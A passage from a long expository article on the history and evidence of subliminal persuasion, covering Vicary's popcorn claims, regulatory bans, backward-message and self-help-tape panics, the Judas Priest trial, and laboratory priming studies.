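Melvin DeFleur and Robert Petranoff went further in *A Televised Test of Subliminal Persuasion* (1959) by comparing hidden messages with ordinary ones. The hidden messages produced no convincing effect. In another week the researchers used conventional advertisements designed to attract as much attention as possible, and sales rose by 282 per cent. The experiment could therefore detect advertising that worked, which makes the failure of the hidden messages more informative. It can't rule out a small effect, though,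 because week-to-week variation in sales could hide one.

The comparison also supports a commercial objection that Weir raised in 1957. A weak message would cost an advertiser as much to broadcast as a strong one, so Weir saw no reason to buy the weak one. Even a hidden message with a small real effect would have been a poor purchase if an open advertisement in the same slot sold far more.

Henry Link, president of a testing company called the Psychological Corporation, made the most direct challenge to Vicary. He proposed a controlled trial of the machine, supervised by an independent research firm. In the trial, purchases of Coca-Cola and popcorn did not change, according to Pratkanis, who relies on an account published in 1984. This was the only one of these tests to measure the purchases Vicary had made claims about. Pratkanis gives neither the number of people nor the sales figures,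 so it is impossible to say how small an effect the trial could have detected.

These tests make it very unlikely that hidden messages could produce anything like a 57.5 per cent rise in sales. They do not rule out a rise of 1 or 2 per cent, which would have required far larger trials to detect. They also provide little evidence about whether a faint word can affect a quick response in a laboratory, which is a much more modest claim.

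### What Vicary admitted

Vicary began to play down his invention within weeks of announcing it. In November 1957 he said that the messages could reach only viewers who were psychologically receptive, and in January 1958 he called the technique "a very weak persuader". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with a 57.5 per cent rise, but he had a reason to sound modest because he was trying to reassure regulators at the time.

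In 1962, after the company had closed, Vicary gave an interview to *Advertising Age*, which Pratkanis quotes. Vicary said that the company "hadn't done any research, except what was needed for filing for a patent". He said he had held only a minor interest in it and had "a small amount of data—too small to be meaningful", and that the company should not have used what it had for promotion. He supposed that all he had accomplished was to "put a new word into common usage".

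Many writers describe Vicary's statement as a confession that he invented the study. Pratkanis calls it an admission that he fabricated the study to attract customers to a failing business, and Vokey writes that Vicary admitted he had "made the whole thing up". But the statement is a weaker admission than that. A small amount of data might mean a few evenings' takings, or technical trials of the projector with no sales figures at all. It cannot easily mean six weeks of sales to 45,699 people. Either the company invented its figures, or it based them on something far smaller than the test it announced.

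The cinema's manager told *Motion Picture Daily* that the experiment had had no impact, according to Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015). This suggests that some kind of trial did take place. The manager was in a good position to know what the snack counter had sold, but also had customers to reassure. If the statement is accurate, Vicary's company announced a success that the cinema had not seen. Otherwise, there may have been no trial. Either way, the published percentages are not evidence that the messages worked.

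The stronger version of the confession is one of several details that changed as people retold the story. Vokey dates the study to 1956 and gives the Canadian message as "Call Now", while Pratkanis gives it as "Phone Now". The *Wall Street Journal* had described audiences watching "Hollywood's newest epics", but later accounts mention only *Picnic*. Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?* lengthens the popcorn message to "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" and puts the increase higher, at 57.8 per cent. An account in the advertising magazine B&T swaps the two products, giving Coca-Cola the larger rise. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) credits Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* with bringing Vicary's ideas to the public, but the book came out five months before the press conference.

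## Bans on subliminal messages, adopted without proof of an effect

American broadcasters banned subliminal messages from radio and television in May 1958, eight months after Vicary's press conference. That November, the British government said that existing law excluded them. Neither had evidence that the messages worked. Congress never passed a law against subliminal advertising, although people often say that the United States made it illegal. American stations are subject to a policy statement from 1974, and the federal regulations that forbid the technique apply to alcohol advertisements.

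### Washington, 1957 and 1958

In the autumn of 1957, about 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about hidden advertising. According to Broadcasting, they feared that someone could sneak a candidate's name into the nation's subconscious. The commission's chairman, John Doerfer, replied that, according to some trade reports, stations were already using the technique. Representative William Dawson of Utah immediately demanded an injunction. Broadcasting Telecasting checked and found no station that had used it, but two weeks later the magazine learned that a station in Bangor, Maine, had been using it for two months.

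Doerfer pointed out that the commission could not censor broadcasts, but could consider a station's advertising when its licence came up for renewal. He also doubted that the commission had full jurisdiction. Yet Harry Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from the early 1980s, records that in the same year the commission gave Senator Charles Potter a list of powers it could use. It settled for a public notice advising stations to proceed with "caution". Vicary told Broadcasting Telecasting that he did not fear regulation and wanted everyone to know "the rules of the road".

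On 13 January 1958 his company flashed "Eat Popcorn" during a television programme shown to members of Congress, officials, reporters and broadcasters in Washington. First Things' *Eat Popcorn* quotes the trade paper *Printer's Ink* as saying that "having not seen it, as forecast, the FCC and Congressmen seemed satisfied". Potter joked that he wanted a hot dog. The company also said that its messages could not turn a Republican into a Democrat but could "get out the vote". The claim about turnout was not reassuring, because turnout decides close elections, but the company had no better evidence for it than for its claim about popcorn.

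Marsha Appel, who used to run research at the American Association of Advertising Agencies, writes in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* that subliminal advertising escaped a legal ban because of the demonstration. But five weeks after the demonstration, Representative Jim Wright of Texas introduced a bill to outlaw it on television. Television Digest reported that each offence would carry a fine of up to $5,000, 30 days in jail, or both. Wright considered the technique an invasion of privacy and thought unscrupulous politicians could use it to "brainwash" the public. Schiller counts two such bills in the House of Representatives, and both died in committee.

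The industry acted instead. The National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters sent out a memo on the subject in November 1957 and wrote a ban into its radio and television codes in May 1958. The codes were voluntary. The association provided no means of enforcing the ban and, according to Schiller, never looked for violations.

### Britain reads an old law

Britain's commercial television stations operated under the Television Act 1954, which required advertisements to be clearly distinguishable from the rest of the programme. An advertisement that nobody can see breaks that rule whether or not it increases sales. In November 1958 an MP asked about a Welsh and West Country station that had been flashing the words "keep watching". Ernest Marples, the minister responsible, answered that subliminal advertising would break the Act (Hansard, 1958). The station had assured its supervisor,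 the Independent Television Authority, that viewers could plainly see the sign. It had stopped using the sign on 21 October, and Marples mentioned no penalty.

The authority went further than the Act and prohibited all subliminal transmissions, in programmes as well as advertisements. It left open a possible exception for scientific programmes that examined the technique openly. The BBC had already broadcast such an experiment in 1956, using a hidden four-word news item. Of the 430 viewers who replied, 150 claimed to have perceived it, but only 20 got it right.

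Parliament later made the ban explicit in the Communications Act 2003, which requires the regulator Ofcom to set standards that exclude techniques for influencing people's minds without their being fully aware of it. Unlike an industry promise, this requirement is legally binding, and it covers programmes as well as advertisements.

### "Get It" and the notice of 1974

The American code faced its first serious test in late 1973, when stations across the country showed a 60-second advertisement for a memory game called Husker Du. The words "Get It" appeared in single frames at four points, and viewers noticed and complained. The Analog Age's *The Husker Du Subliminal Scandal* (2023), drawing on a *New York Times* report, recounts that the broadcasters' association alerted stations and most of them cut out the frames. The game's distributor also sent telegrams asking stations to remove them.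 Its marketing manager said he had missed the frames when he approved the advertisement, and blamed "an exuberant young man" at the production firm who thought he had invented something new.

Some stations kept showing the uncut version. Robert Choate, a consumer advocate, said he had seen it in New York on 19 December and that it was still running in Chicago, Detroit and Tucson. The New York and Tucson stations did not subscribe to the industry's code, so its ban did not apply to them. Choate complained to the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertisers.

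On 24 January 1974 the FCC declared that stations using subliminal techniques were acting against the public interest. "Whether effective or not," it wrote, "such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive." This was a change from a 1971 bulletin, in which the commission had accepted hidden messages in entertainment programmes. There seems to have been no penalty over the game itself.

In 1978 the commission also made what Time called an emergency exception for a Midwestern station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas. Police were hunting a serial killer, and a hidden message urged him to contact their chief, but he did not. Officials evidently thought that a good enough purpose could outweigh any wrong in covert influence itself.

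### What American law forbids

*Time* also wrote that subliminal techniques had been against FCC policy since 1957, but that year the commission had only advised caution. Schiller points out that even the 1974 notice lacks the force of a regulation. The broadcasting rules in the Code of Federal Regulations include an entry called *Subliminal perception* (1979) that could easily be mistaken for a ban, but it only refers readers to the notice and to a 1977 bulletin.

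Under the notice, a station that knowingly broadcast hidden messages could have trouble renewing its licence, because stations must serve the public interest. In its manual for the public, the FCC still says that subliminal programming is inconsistent with this duty, whether or not it works. But the commission's authority over stations does not extend to the companies that make or pay for advertisements. NNBW's *Industry sees hidden-message ad talk as undisguised hooey* notes that the 1974 policy did not bar advertisers from using subliminal messages.

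Advertisers do have to obey the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In 1981 a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission told Schiller that a case about hidden messages would require proof that someone had used them intentionally and that they had a significant effect on commerce. On that view, an advertiser faced little legal risk if its hidden message failed, even though a station that carried the message would have breached its duty. The lawyer also said that no rival advertiser had complained since 1974. Schiller found another gap in the law, whose penalties for false advertising do not apply to broadcasters and advertising agencies that identify whoever supplied the advertisement.

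Alcohol is the real exception, because federal rules bind the advertiser directly. *Prohibited practices*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids "subliminal or similar techniques" in advertisements for distilled spirits, and a parallel section does so for beer and other malt drinks. The rules define these techniques as attempts to convey a message through images or sounds "of a very brief nature" that people cannot perceive at a normal level of awareness. That wording fits a flash on a screen but doesn't obviously fit a picture hidden in a printed advertisement, which was what worried the campaigners who had petitioned for a rule in 1979.

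### "RATS"

During the 2000 presidential campaign, the Republican National Committee ran a television advertisement attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan. As the word "bureaucrats" appeared, its last four letters, "rats", filled one frame by themselves. PBS NewsHour's *Bush Defends "Rats" Ad* (2000) describes white capitals larger than any other word in the advertisement, on screen for a thirtieth of a second. The advertisement had run for two weeks before the Gore campaign pointed out the frame. The Republicans said they had wanted to make the advertisement more visually interesting, and George W. Bush remarked that "one frame out of 900" hardly made a conspiracy, according to CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC*.

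Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, complained to the FCC. The commission could not act against either campaign, so it wrote to 217 television stations that might have shown the advertisement. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* reports that it asked each station how often it had run the advertisement and whether anyone there had known about the word. The commission's Enforcement Bureau penalised no station and answered the senators in 2001 in a letter filed as *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux*.

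A station that missed the frame had not knowingly broadcast anything hidden. The party that made the advertisement knew what was in it, but the policy did not apply to the party.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's ban is in the commercial television industry's code of practice, which a government regulator oversees. Crikey (2008) quotes the clause, which covers any technique intended to convey information through messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness". In October 2007, Network Ten flashed the logos of sponsors, including KFC and Toyota, while introducing the nominees in its broadcast of a music awards ceremony. The television programme *Media Watch* exposed this, and several people complained. ScreenHub's *ACMA* reports that the regulator checked the recording frame by frame and found a breach. iTnews' *Channel Ten guilty of subliminal ads* reports that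 Ten's punishment was a stern warning.

*Media Watch* then asked the regulator where the line was. The regulator explained that a two-frame flash was near the threshold and so forbidden, while a three-frame flash was at or above it and so allowed, according to iTnews' *ACMA gives green light for more subliminal ads*. Australian television showed 25 frames a second, so the difference was a twenty-fifth of a second. A frame count is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for brightness. Most viewers could miss a faint word shown for three frames yet easily notice a bright logo shown for two.

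The European Union has the broadest ban. Article 9 of its Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), and each member state must put this rule into national law. The ban covers advertising and sponsorship but not the content of a drama or a news programme. Member states enforce the ban, which makes it hard to know how often anyone has been penalised. The European Commission has since cited the directive in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which has its own ban on subliminal techniques.

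| Rule | Status | Who must obey | Outcome of a known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' codes, 1958 | Voluntary industry code | Stations that subscribed | "Get It": most stations cut the frames |
| UK Television Act 1954, as read in 1958 | Law | Commercial television | "Keep watching": no penalty mentioned |
| FCC notice, 1974 | Policy applied through licences | Stations | "RATS": inquiry, no penalty |
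| US alcohol advertising rules | Federal regulation | Alcohol advertisers | No well-known case |
| Australian television code | Industry code with a regulator | Commercial stations | Network Ten: warning |
| EU directive, Article 9 | Law, through member states | Advertising and sponsorship on covered media services | Varies by country |

### Should regulators ban something that may not work?

The FCC's phrase "whether effective or not" contains the main argument for a ban. Trying to influence people without their knowledge is wrong in itself, just as attempted burglary is a crime even if it fails. This argument doesn't depend on whether subliminal messages work, so the failed tests of the 1950s don't weaken it. But it does require evidence of intent, which is hard to get. The game's distributor blamed a young man's enthusiasm, and the Republicans blamed a visual effect. Either explanation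 may have been true.

Supporters can add that honest advertisers lose nothing. In 1981, the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms held a hearing on the proposed alcohol rule. The brewer Schlitz and the main spirits trade association endorsed the ban. A larger group, including Coors and Seagram, called it an unnecessary burden, arguing that nobody used the technique or that other rules already covered it. They were objecting to pointless regulation, and a company that hid nothing would have had little to change. A rule about brief images is a greater burden on people who edit film quickly for ordinary reasons, because it can apply to their work too.

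A ban might also protect people if someone later invents a version that works. Lawmakers can more easily forbid a practice before an industry has money invested in it. But the protection depends on how the ban defines the practice. A rule limited to very brief images and sounds would miss a successful method that used something else, while the British wording would probably cover it.

Opponents answer that a ban makes the myth more credible, because people reasonably assume that governments only prohibit things that have an effect. Vicary's willingness to accept rules fits this argument, since regulating his machine would have implied that it was powerful. But nobody seems to have measured whether bans increased belief in hidden messages. Key's *Subliminal Seduction*, which revived the fear in the United States, came out in 1973, before the FCC's notice.

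There is better evidence that the debate over subliminal messages draws attention away from other practices. The alcohol bureau had made ten other proposals for the advertising and labelling of drinks, but Schiller reports that the argument over subliminals soon overshadowed them. Similarly, in 2000 the senators complained about one frame of an advertisement whose other 899 frames were openly meant to change votes. The fairness of the advertisement's claims about Gore's plan mattered more to voters than that one frame.

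Enforcement has been as difficult as opponents predicted. Charles Adams of the advertising agencies' association told the 1981 hearing that a hidden advertisement would require collusion among the advertiser, the agency, the production house and the station, and that somebody would surely notice. He admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody was checking. If the distributor's story about "Get It" was true, one person at a production firm was enough to insert a hidden message. Also in 1981, an FCC officer told Schiller that "no one has been caught doing it yet".

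The known cases came to light because somebody saw the message. A regulator that relies on complaints will therefore miss well-hidden messages, so the small number of cases cannot show that the practice is rare. Appel cites other evidence that it is rare, a 1994 survey of advertising practitioners, clients and media specialists which concluded that the industry does not use subliminal advertising. The respondents had an obvious reason to deny using it, but they also had a commercial reason not to use it, since open advertisements had performed much better.

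The bans have imposed little burden and, on this record, prevented little harm. They make more sense as rules about honesty than as protection from a proven danger, and a rule about honesty need not mention subliminal messages. Marples could exclude them under an existing requirement that viewers be able to recognise an advertisement. American law similarly requires stations to disclose who paid for what they broadcast, which the FCC bases on the public's right to know "who is trying to persuade them". Such rules also apply to advertisements disguised as news, which are fully visible to viewers.

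## Hidden messages in pictures, records and self-help tapes, 1973 to 1991

In 1962 James Vicary conceded that he had too little data to be meaningful. The fear of hidden messages returned in 1973, when Wilson Bryan Key, who taught at the University of Western Ontario, published *Subliminal Seduction*, the first of four books in which he argued that advertisers were steering the public with hidden sexual images. In the early 1980s preachers accused rock bands of hiding satanic messages in their records, and by the end of the decade companies were selling self-help tapes with hidden messages. Psychologists tested all three kinds of message, and none had the claimed effects.

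Vicary's admission had done little to weaken the belief. Pratkanis counts four waves of American interest in hidden influence, the first around 1900, and thinks they followed a similar pattern, in which someone reports an effect, others fail to repeat it, and the public goes on believing the original report. When he asked a manufacturer of self-help tapes for evidence that they worked, the manufacturer cited the popcorn study. Pratkanis also thinks Key benefited from many Americans' distrust of government and business in the 1970s. Anyone with a magazine could also join in by looking for hidden images, and some teachers sent their pupils to the library to find them.

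### Words in the ice cubes

Key's best-known example was an advertisement for Gilbey's gin, in which he saw the word "sex" in the ice cubes. He also saw it on Ritz crackers, and later told a court that it was on both sides. He showed the gin advertisement to more than a thousand people, and 62 per cent said that they felt "aroused", "romantic" or "sensuous". Pratkanis objects that there was no control group. A second group should have seen the same picture with the ice cubes retouched.

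Another of Key's studies had the same weakness. He showed students an advertisement for four kinds of rum, and 80 per cent preferred the same one. Key credited the words "u buy", which he said were printed backwards in the picture. Vokey points out that this rum was darker than the others, came in a larger bottle, and was the only one with "extra special" on its label and the only one in a brandy snifter. Vokey showed the advertisement to dozens of colleagues and students, and none could find the backward words.

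Key also claimed that hidden sexual images made advertisements easier to remember. He cited a study in which 95 per cent of college-age men could recall a *Playboy* advertisement a month later. The advertisement showed a naked woman, so hidden images are hardly needed to explain why the men remembered it.

In 1985 Vokey and his colleague Don Read published a controlled test of the claim about memory. They embedded the word "sex" three or four times in each picture in one set of holiday slides, embedded a meaningless three-letter syllable in a second set, and left a third set unaltered. Viewers saw equal numbers of each kind and then took a memory test. They recognised the slides containing "sex" no better than the others, and Brannon and Brock report that a second test two days later gave the same result.

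None of the viewers had noticed the word, but they could see it once someone pointed it out. It was therefore below the subjective threshold and above the objective one, where a hidden message is most likely to work, so its failure is more informative than the failure of a flash too faint for anyone to see. The experiment does not show whether a hidden word could arouse people or sell them gin, but Key had no controlled evidence that it could.

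### Records played backwards

In the autumn of 1982 Gary Greenwald, a preacher from California, filled a hall in Lethbridge, Alberta, for two days of lectures on rock music, after which the audience smashed records at a rally. He said that songs by Queen, Led Zeppelin and other bands contained evil messages when played backwards. He claimed that listeners absorbed these messages unconsciously when the records were played forwards, and so could not resist them. (Anthony Greenwald, the psychologist who tested self-help tapes, is a different person.)

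A few bands did put backward messages on their records, mostly as jokes after the accusations had become famous. Pink Floyd's album *The Wall* has one that congratulates the listener on finding it. But most of the alleged messages were coincidences. Reversed speech still sounds like speech, and a listener who knows what to expect can usually find it. For example, "Jesus loves you" played backwards sounds a little like "we smell sausage", at least to someone expecting those words.

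Vokey and Read tested what people could hear without such help. Listeners to reversed songs could tell whether the singer was a man or a woman, presumably because reversal doesn't change the pitch of a voice. They heard no words until the experimenters told them which ones to listen for, and then they heard those words.

This result left open the possibility that a message might influence people who cannot make it out. Vokey and Read therefore ran further experiments with messages that had been recorded and then reversed, so they knew the messages were present. They found no sign that the meaning affected listeners, consciously or otherwise. The preacher's evidence was that young people who listened to rock music were more likely to take drugs and have casual sex. He could have found the same pattern even if rock had no influence, because young people do more of all three.

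Arkansas and California passed bills requiring warning labels on records with backward messages, according to Brannon and Brock. Vokey also writes that campaigners for such labels sometimes succeeded, but names no states. These bills are easy to confuse with later ones about explicit lyrics, which legislators in more than a dozen states defeated in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990). Backward messages are harder to check for than swearing. An official enforcing a law on them would have had to decide which records contained them, and a suggestible official could have found one on almost any record.

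### The self-help tapes

By the early 1990s Americans were spending more than $50 million a year on subliminal self-help tapes, and some sets cost as much as $400. Buyers heard music or ocean waves, but the makers said the tapes also contained inaudible messages that would help listeners lose weight, gain confidence or bowl better. One company promised up to 85,000 positive suggestions on a 60-minute cassette, or almost 24 a second, which is too fast for anyone to follow even at full volume.

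Some tapes may have contained no messages. The psychologist Philip Merikle had several analysed for traces of speech in 1988, and the analysis found none. Even when a tape did contain speech, the voice was very quiet and played at the same time as much louder music, so the ear had no obvious way to recover it. A film can avoid this problem by flashing a word on the screen by itself for an instant.

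The tapes' instructions made failure hard to recognise. Gateways Institute told buyers of its self-confidence tape that results might come within the first few playings or take several weeks, according to instructions reprinted by the National Academies Press. It also suggested reading the script aloud every night before bed, so a buyer who gained confidence could not have known whether the hidden voice had helped.

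Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, separated the effect of a tape's content from the effect of the user's expectations. They ran the same experiment three times, with 237 people in all. For the first run, in Santa Cruz, California, they advertised for volunteers who wanted to try the tapes, because these people resembled real customers. The volunteers took three tests of memory and three of self-esteem. Each then received a randomly assigned commercial tape, made to improve either memory or self-esteem. Both kinds played classical music.

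Half of the tapes had the wrong label, so some people who thought they had a memory tape actually had a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. The experiment was double-blind, so neither volunteers nor staff knew what was on each tape. Volunteers listened at home every day for five weeks, the period the manufacturer recommended, and the researchers tried to contact them about once a week with encouragement. Only a handful dropped out. The rest repeated all the tests and said whether they thought the tape had worked.

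Crossing the two labels with the two kinds of content produced four groups:

| What was on the tape | Label said "memory" | Label said "self-esteem" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory messages | Content and expectation should both improve memory | Content should improve memory; expectation should improve self-esteem |
| Self-esteem messages | Content should improve self-esteem; expectation should improve memory | Content and expectation should both improve self-esteem |

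If all the tapes had been labelled correctly, better memory among people with memory tapes could have come from either the hidden messages or the hope of improvement. Mislabelling some tapes let the researchers separate the two effects. They could find the effect of the messages by comparing the top row with the bottom row, since each row contained both labels. Comparing the columns gave the effect of the label in the same way.

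The messages had no detectable effect. People who heard memory messages did no better on the memory tests than people who heard self-esteem messages, and the self-esteem messages raised self-esteem no more than the memory messages did. Yet more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the area named on the label. The researchers called this an illusory placebo effect, because the label led people to believe they had made a particular improvement but did not produce it.

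Pratkanis, one of the researchers, says that combining the three runs let them detect quite small effects. With 237 people split evenly between the two kinds of tape, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Adjusting for each person's starting score would let the researchers detect a somewhat smaller difference. They could still have missed a tiny benefit, though the tapes' makers had promised a larger one.

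On average, the volunteers improved on both memory and self-esteem, whichever tape and label they had. The researchers called this a general placebo effect, but they had no group without tapes for comparison. Volunteers may have done better on the memory tests because they were taking them for the second time. People may also have volunteered when their self-esteem was unusually low, in which case it would probably have risen anyway.

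A later experiment, *Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem*, included a waiting group that received no tape. Self-esteem rose in every group that listened to something, including one that heard only music but believed it contained messages, and did not rise in the waiting group. This supports the placebo explanation for self-esteem. Some customers probably did feel better, but they would have improved just as much with music alone if they believed it contained messages.

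Weight is harder to change by expectation alone. For *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1992), Merikle and Skanes recruited overweight women who thought such tapes might work. One group used commercial weight-loss tapes, another used similar tapes without the hidden messages, and a third used none. All the women were weighed weekly for five weeks, and those with the real tapes lost no more weight than the others. In another study, 270 Los Angeles police recruits listened to music for 24 weeks, with or without hidden messages about the law or marksmanship. The messages didn't improve the recruits' knowledge of the law or their marksmanship. Pratkanis counts nine independent studies of self-help tapes by 1992, none of which found the benefit the makers claimed.

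Even Kachelski and colleagues (1999), who defend laboratory findings on subliminal perception, set aside self-help tapes, backward messages and words hidden in pictures because research had convincingly shown that these do not work.

### The Judas Priest trial

On 23 December 1985, two young men in Sparks, Nevada, attempted suicide together after spending hours drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to *Stained Class*, a 1978 album by the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Raymond Belknap, 18, died. James Vance, 20, survived with severe injuries and died in 1988. Their families sued the band and CBS Records for $6.2 million (Newton, 1990, *Rob Halford forced to defend Judas Priest's name against suicide lawsuit*).

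The families first blamed the lyrics. But American courts treat lyrics as protected speech, and a similar suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne failed in California for that reason. By the time the case went to trial in Reno in the summer of 1990, the families were blaming hidden messages instead. The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020) reports that they alleged seven hidden commands to "Do it" in one song, "Better by You, Better than Me". They also alleged that the album contained backward messages.

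The new argument succeeded at first. Before the trial, Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled that the constitutional protection of free speech did not cover subliminal messages. He reasoned that people who are unaware of a message cannot argue with it or learn from it, and that they have a right to avoid speech they do not want. The psychologist Timothy Moore, a defence witness, remarks in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony* (1996) that this logic holds if subliminal messages have the power the families attributed to them, which was the question in dispute.

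The alleged command, "do it," means nothing unless the listener already has some "it" in mind, and the families could not argue that the audible lyrics supplied one, because those were protected. As Moore explains, they had to concede that the two men were already suicidal and argue that the message had triggered the impulse. This made the claim harder to refute, because even if thousands of other people had heard the song without harm, the families could reply that those listeners had not been suicidal.

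Their main scientific support came from Howard Shevrin, a psychologist at the University of Michigan. Shevrin testified that, as he read the evidence, the message "could have been a contributory cause". Key also supported the families, telling the court that subliminal messages could be found in the Sistine Chapel and Sears catalogues, and that science was what you could get away with at any given time. Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?* names him as a witness for the families, but Vokey, who advised the defence, recalls that the judge heard him before the trial and then refused to let him testify at it. Either way, the judge seems to have put little weight on what he said.

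Vokey and Read gave the defence their evidence on backward messages. The band's guitarist, Glenn Tipton, made the same point when he played the album backwards in a studio and soon found "Hey ma, my chair's broken". The singer, Rob Halford, said the supposed command came from the way he breathed out between lyrics, combined with a guitar sound, and he sang the song unaccompanied in court to demonstrate. The defence also described the two men's troubled lives, including their difficulties with work and the law.

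Vance had given several explanations before he died. He first told the police that life was bad, and later cited the lyrics of a different song on the album. He also said that he and Belknap had suddenly received "a suicide message" while listening. His distress was real, but he could not have known whether a sound he had not consciously heard had affected him.

On 24 August 1990 Judge Whitehead ruled for the band and CBS. He accepted that something like "Do it" was on the record, but found that the sounds had come together by accident and that the families had not proved anyone put them there on purpose. According to Ultimate Classic Rock, he said people could make them out only after someone had located, isolated and amplified them.

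The judge was more cautious about causation than many accounts of the verdict suggest. He found that the research presented did not establish that subliminal stimuli "may precipitate conduct of this magnitude", and that the strongest evidence showed only anxiety, distress or tension. He concluded that the families had failed to prove their case. He did not rule that hidden messages could never contribute to a suicide, or say what would have happened if the band had inserted the words deliberately. Brannon and Brock complain that the verdict left the possibility open, but a civil court has to decide whether one side has proved its claim about one event, and the judge could do that without settling the general question.

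The band won, but CBS spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the defence, and the head of the American recording academy predicted that companies would become more cautious about lyrics. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reports that in 1992 the Supreme Court left in place rulings for Osbourne in two more suicide cases. Later lawsuits over chatbots and suicide raise the question of causation again, but in these cases there is a record of words that the user plainly read.

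### What the public believed

Surveys show that belief in subliminal advertising went well beyond the evidence for it. In 1958, nine months after Vicary's press conference, 41 per cent of Americans in one poll had heard of it. By the early 1980s the figure was 81 per cent, and more than 68 per cent of those people, or at least 55 per cent of everyone surveyed, thought it worked. Many had learned of it from the media or from courses at school.

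The 1994 survey of advertising professionals that Appel cites concluded that their industry did not use the technique. This doesn't directly contradict the public's answers, which were about whether hidden advertising was effective rather than whether anyone was doing it.

Brannon and Brock suggest several reasons why so many people believed. One is that people like to blame outside forces for choices they regret. If so, belief in hidden manipulation should be strongest for products that disappoint people or that they enjoy but consider unhealthy, such as cigarettes. Brannon and Brock offer this as speculation, though it would be simple to test. Another reason is that people assume anything present must have an effect, which Key encouraged by pointing to shapes in ice cubes.

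People also tend to think others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. Researchers measure it by asking people how much a message affects them and how much it affects other people. A gap between the answers could mean that people underestimate the effect on themselves, overestimate the effect on others, or both. For Key's hidden words, the evidence suggests that any large estimate of the effect on others was too high.

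The third-person effect can help a panic last, because someone who has never felt manipulated can still worry about everybody else. Davison also proposed that people act on the influence they expect a message to have on others, for example by supporting censorship. The campaigners against backward messages fit this description well, since they listened to the records repeatedly themselves to protect teenagers from them.

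Buyers of self-help tapes had the opposite bias and readily believed that a hidden message had worked on them. They wanted the effect and had paid for it, whereas people don't want to think they bought gin because of a message hidden in an ice cube. People's reports of their own susceptibility therefore depend partly on whether they would welcome being influenced or be embarrassed by it.

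## Subliminal influence in the laboratory, 1970 to 2026

Since 1970 psychologists have found good evidence that stimuli people don't notice can affect them in small ways, such as making a shape slightly more likeable or speeding up the recognition of a related word. Subliminal advertising would have to do much more to get people to buy something, usually hours or days later and after many other influences. A few experiments suggest that a hidden brand name can sway people who already want that kind of product, but attempts to confirm this have had mixed results.

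### Thirst and octagons

In 1970 the marketing researcher Del Hawkins reported that a hidden word could make people thirsty. His participants thought the study measured how quickly people recognise car names. During the task, a device flashed either "Coke" or the meaningless letters "NYTP" for 2.7 milliseconds, 40 times in about 15 minutes. The "Coke" group then rated themselves thirstier. According to Brannon and Brock, this became one of the most widely cited studies in consumer research.

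In 1989 Hawkins and a colleague repeated the experiment as exactly as they could and found no difference in thirst. They suspected that the original control group had reported less thirst by chance. Brannon and Brock praised Hawkins for publishing the failed replication, but they expected that later laboratory successes would also fail to replicate.

A finding about what people like has lasted better. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, showed 24 people ten irregular black octagons, five times each. Each flash lasted one millisecond, and filters dimmed it. The participants then saw ten pairs of octagons, one old and one new in each pair, for one second per pair. They said which shape they liked better and which they had seen before.

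Participants identified the old shape 48 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Yet they preferred it 60 per cent of the time, or in about 144 of 240 choices, where chance predicts 120. Zajonc's later review, *Mere Exposure*, describes a robust general tendency for people to like what they have encountered repeatedly, even when they are unaware of what they saw.

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc suggested that feelings about an object might not depend on recognising it. Lahteenmaki and colleagues (2015) disagree, concluding that emotional judgements depend on visual awareness and come after people identify the object. The dispute matters more to theories of emotion than to advertisers, who want people to buy popcorn, not just to like the word. Brannon and Brock report that, as of 1994, nobody had shown a subliminal effect lasting more than a few minutes.

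Words and logos can also influence people without their awareness. In masked priming, a word or picture appears for an instant before a pattern covers it, and people then respond faster to a related word. The University of Washington announced in *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) that a team led by Anthony Greenwald, who had earlier tested self-help tapes, could reliably influence thinking with hidden words.

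Such effects usually fade within a few hundred milliseconds. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, found a longer-lasting effect with famous logos. After a barely visible logo, people recognised the brand's name 55 milliseconds faster than an unrelated brand name if the name appeared a third of a second later, and 26 milliseconds faster if it appeared five seconds later. Logos such as McDonald's also sped up recognition of associated words such as "hamburger", but only by 21 milliseconds and only at the shortest interval. Recognising a word faster does not by itself show a greater desire for the product.

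### Combining 23 results on consumer choice

By the mid-1990s, five of nine journal reviews had called subliminal advertising ineffective, and the other four disagreed. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) tried to improve on this kind of tally by averaging study results, with more weight given to the more precise ones. It included only studies in which people chose or ranked products or advertisements, or said what they would buy, which left 23 results from nine articles.

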